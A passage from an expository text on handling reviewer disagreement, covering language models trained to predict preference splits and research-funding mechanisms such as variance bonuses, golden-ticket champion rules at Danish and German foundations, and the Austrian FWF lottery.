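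Automated judges can also learn to predict how people will split. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another, using the Brier score as the reward. Their predictions were typically off by 28 and 30 percentage points. Rescaling the untrained models' confidence gave errors of 29 and 34 points, so training made a clear difference only for the second model. Some error was unavoidable because the researchers estimated each true share from just ten votes. Those votes came from another language model playing various characters, and real people may be harder to predict.

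### Champions and lotteries in research funding

Research funders have tried some of these ideas on real committees. The simplest is to give extra credit for disagreement among reviewers, as the biomedical researchers in Carson's experiment did. The online discussion *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* quotes a more extreme proposal to fund only projects that some reviewers love and others hate, on the grounds that other funders will support anything everyone likes.

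If the bonus for disagreement is too large, a proposal can gain when a reviewer lowers their score. Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 9, 9 and 5. If the third changes the 5 to a 1, the mean falls by 1.3 points and the variance rises by 10.7. The scientists' bonus of 0.1 points per unit of variance would leave the proposal slightly worse off, but a bonus of 0.2 would leave it better off.

A *champion rule* avoids this by letting a single reviewer secure funding for a proposal whatever the others think. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) reports that the Villum Foundation in Denmark and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany use such rules, often called golden tickets. In the Villum scheme, 21 reviewers read applications without names, and three reviewers independently rate each application. Each reviewer has one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application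 that receives one (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025). The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025) explains that panels seeking consensus may exclude promising ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance".

The rule can greatly improve the odds for a divisive project. In the earlier example, each reviewer is equally likely to give the project a 9 or a 4. If there are three reviewers and funding requires an average of 8, the project has a one-in-eight chance. The chance that at least one reviewer gives it a 9 is seven in eight. Not every 9 will lead to a grant, since each reviewer has only one vote, but the applicant no longer has to please all three.

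Feliciani compares two versions of the rule. Reviewers who must use the ticket before hearing their colleagues' opinions may waste it on a project the panel would have funded anyway. Reviewers who use it after the discussion can avoid that waste, but may be afraid to use it when everyone else dislikes the project. Neither version helps if all the reviewers dislike novelty, because nobody will want to champion a novel project.

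Funders don't yet know whether champions choose well. Few projects win only because of a golden ticket, so Feliciani expects it to take many years to collect enough cases. Villum made its first awards under the scheme in 2017 and has paid for a study of its effects, described in CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*.

A champion rule relies entirely on enthusiasm, and evidence from ordinary reviews gives some reason for concern about that. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, analyzed 16,636 reviews of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, another Danish funder. Only scores from specialists in a proposal's subject predicted how well funded projects did. But specialists were accurate mainly when they disliked a proposal. When they were enthusiastic, they made large errors, usually by expecting too much. However,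 the study measured success by publications, citations and online attention, which may undervalue the unusual work that golden tickets are meant for.

Other funders use lotteries. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program gives small grants for speculative research. An international jury reads anonymized proposals, funds some outright and enters others it considers good enough into a draw. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reported that 81% of winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants accepted the lottery as a method for this program, though about half of each group thought it increased the risk of funding poor projects. Most applicants said the lottery hadn't affected how they prepared their proposals, but many hadn't known about it.

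Citations to the funded projects varied more than those to the fund's ordinary grants, as one would hope from a program that takes risks. But the program also differs in its aims, its anonymous review and the size of its grants, so this result can't be attributed to the lottery alone. The evaluation also argues that the lottery itself favours novelty, because applicants in the draw were more likely to win if their earlier work combined unusual fields. A fair draw can't favour anyone, so that pattern must come from chance or something else in the data. A lottery can, however, stop reviewers from marking down novel proposals that have passed the quality threshold.

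The jury's choices may be more informative. Among applicants who answered the survey, 57% of those funded outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the differences could be due to chance. Still, the survey shows no sign that the jury avoided risky ideas, and its members knew that the program was meant to find them. A funder that wants bold proposals should therefore tell its reviewers so, whatever voting rule it uses.
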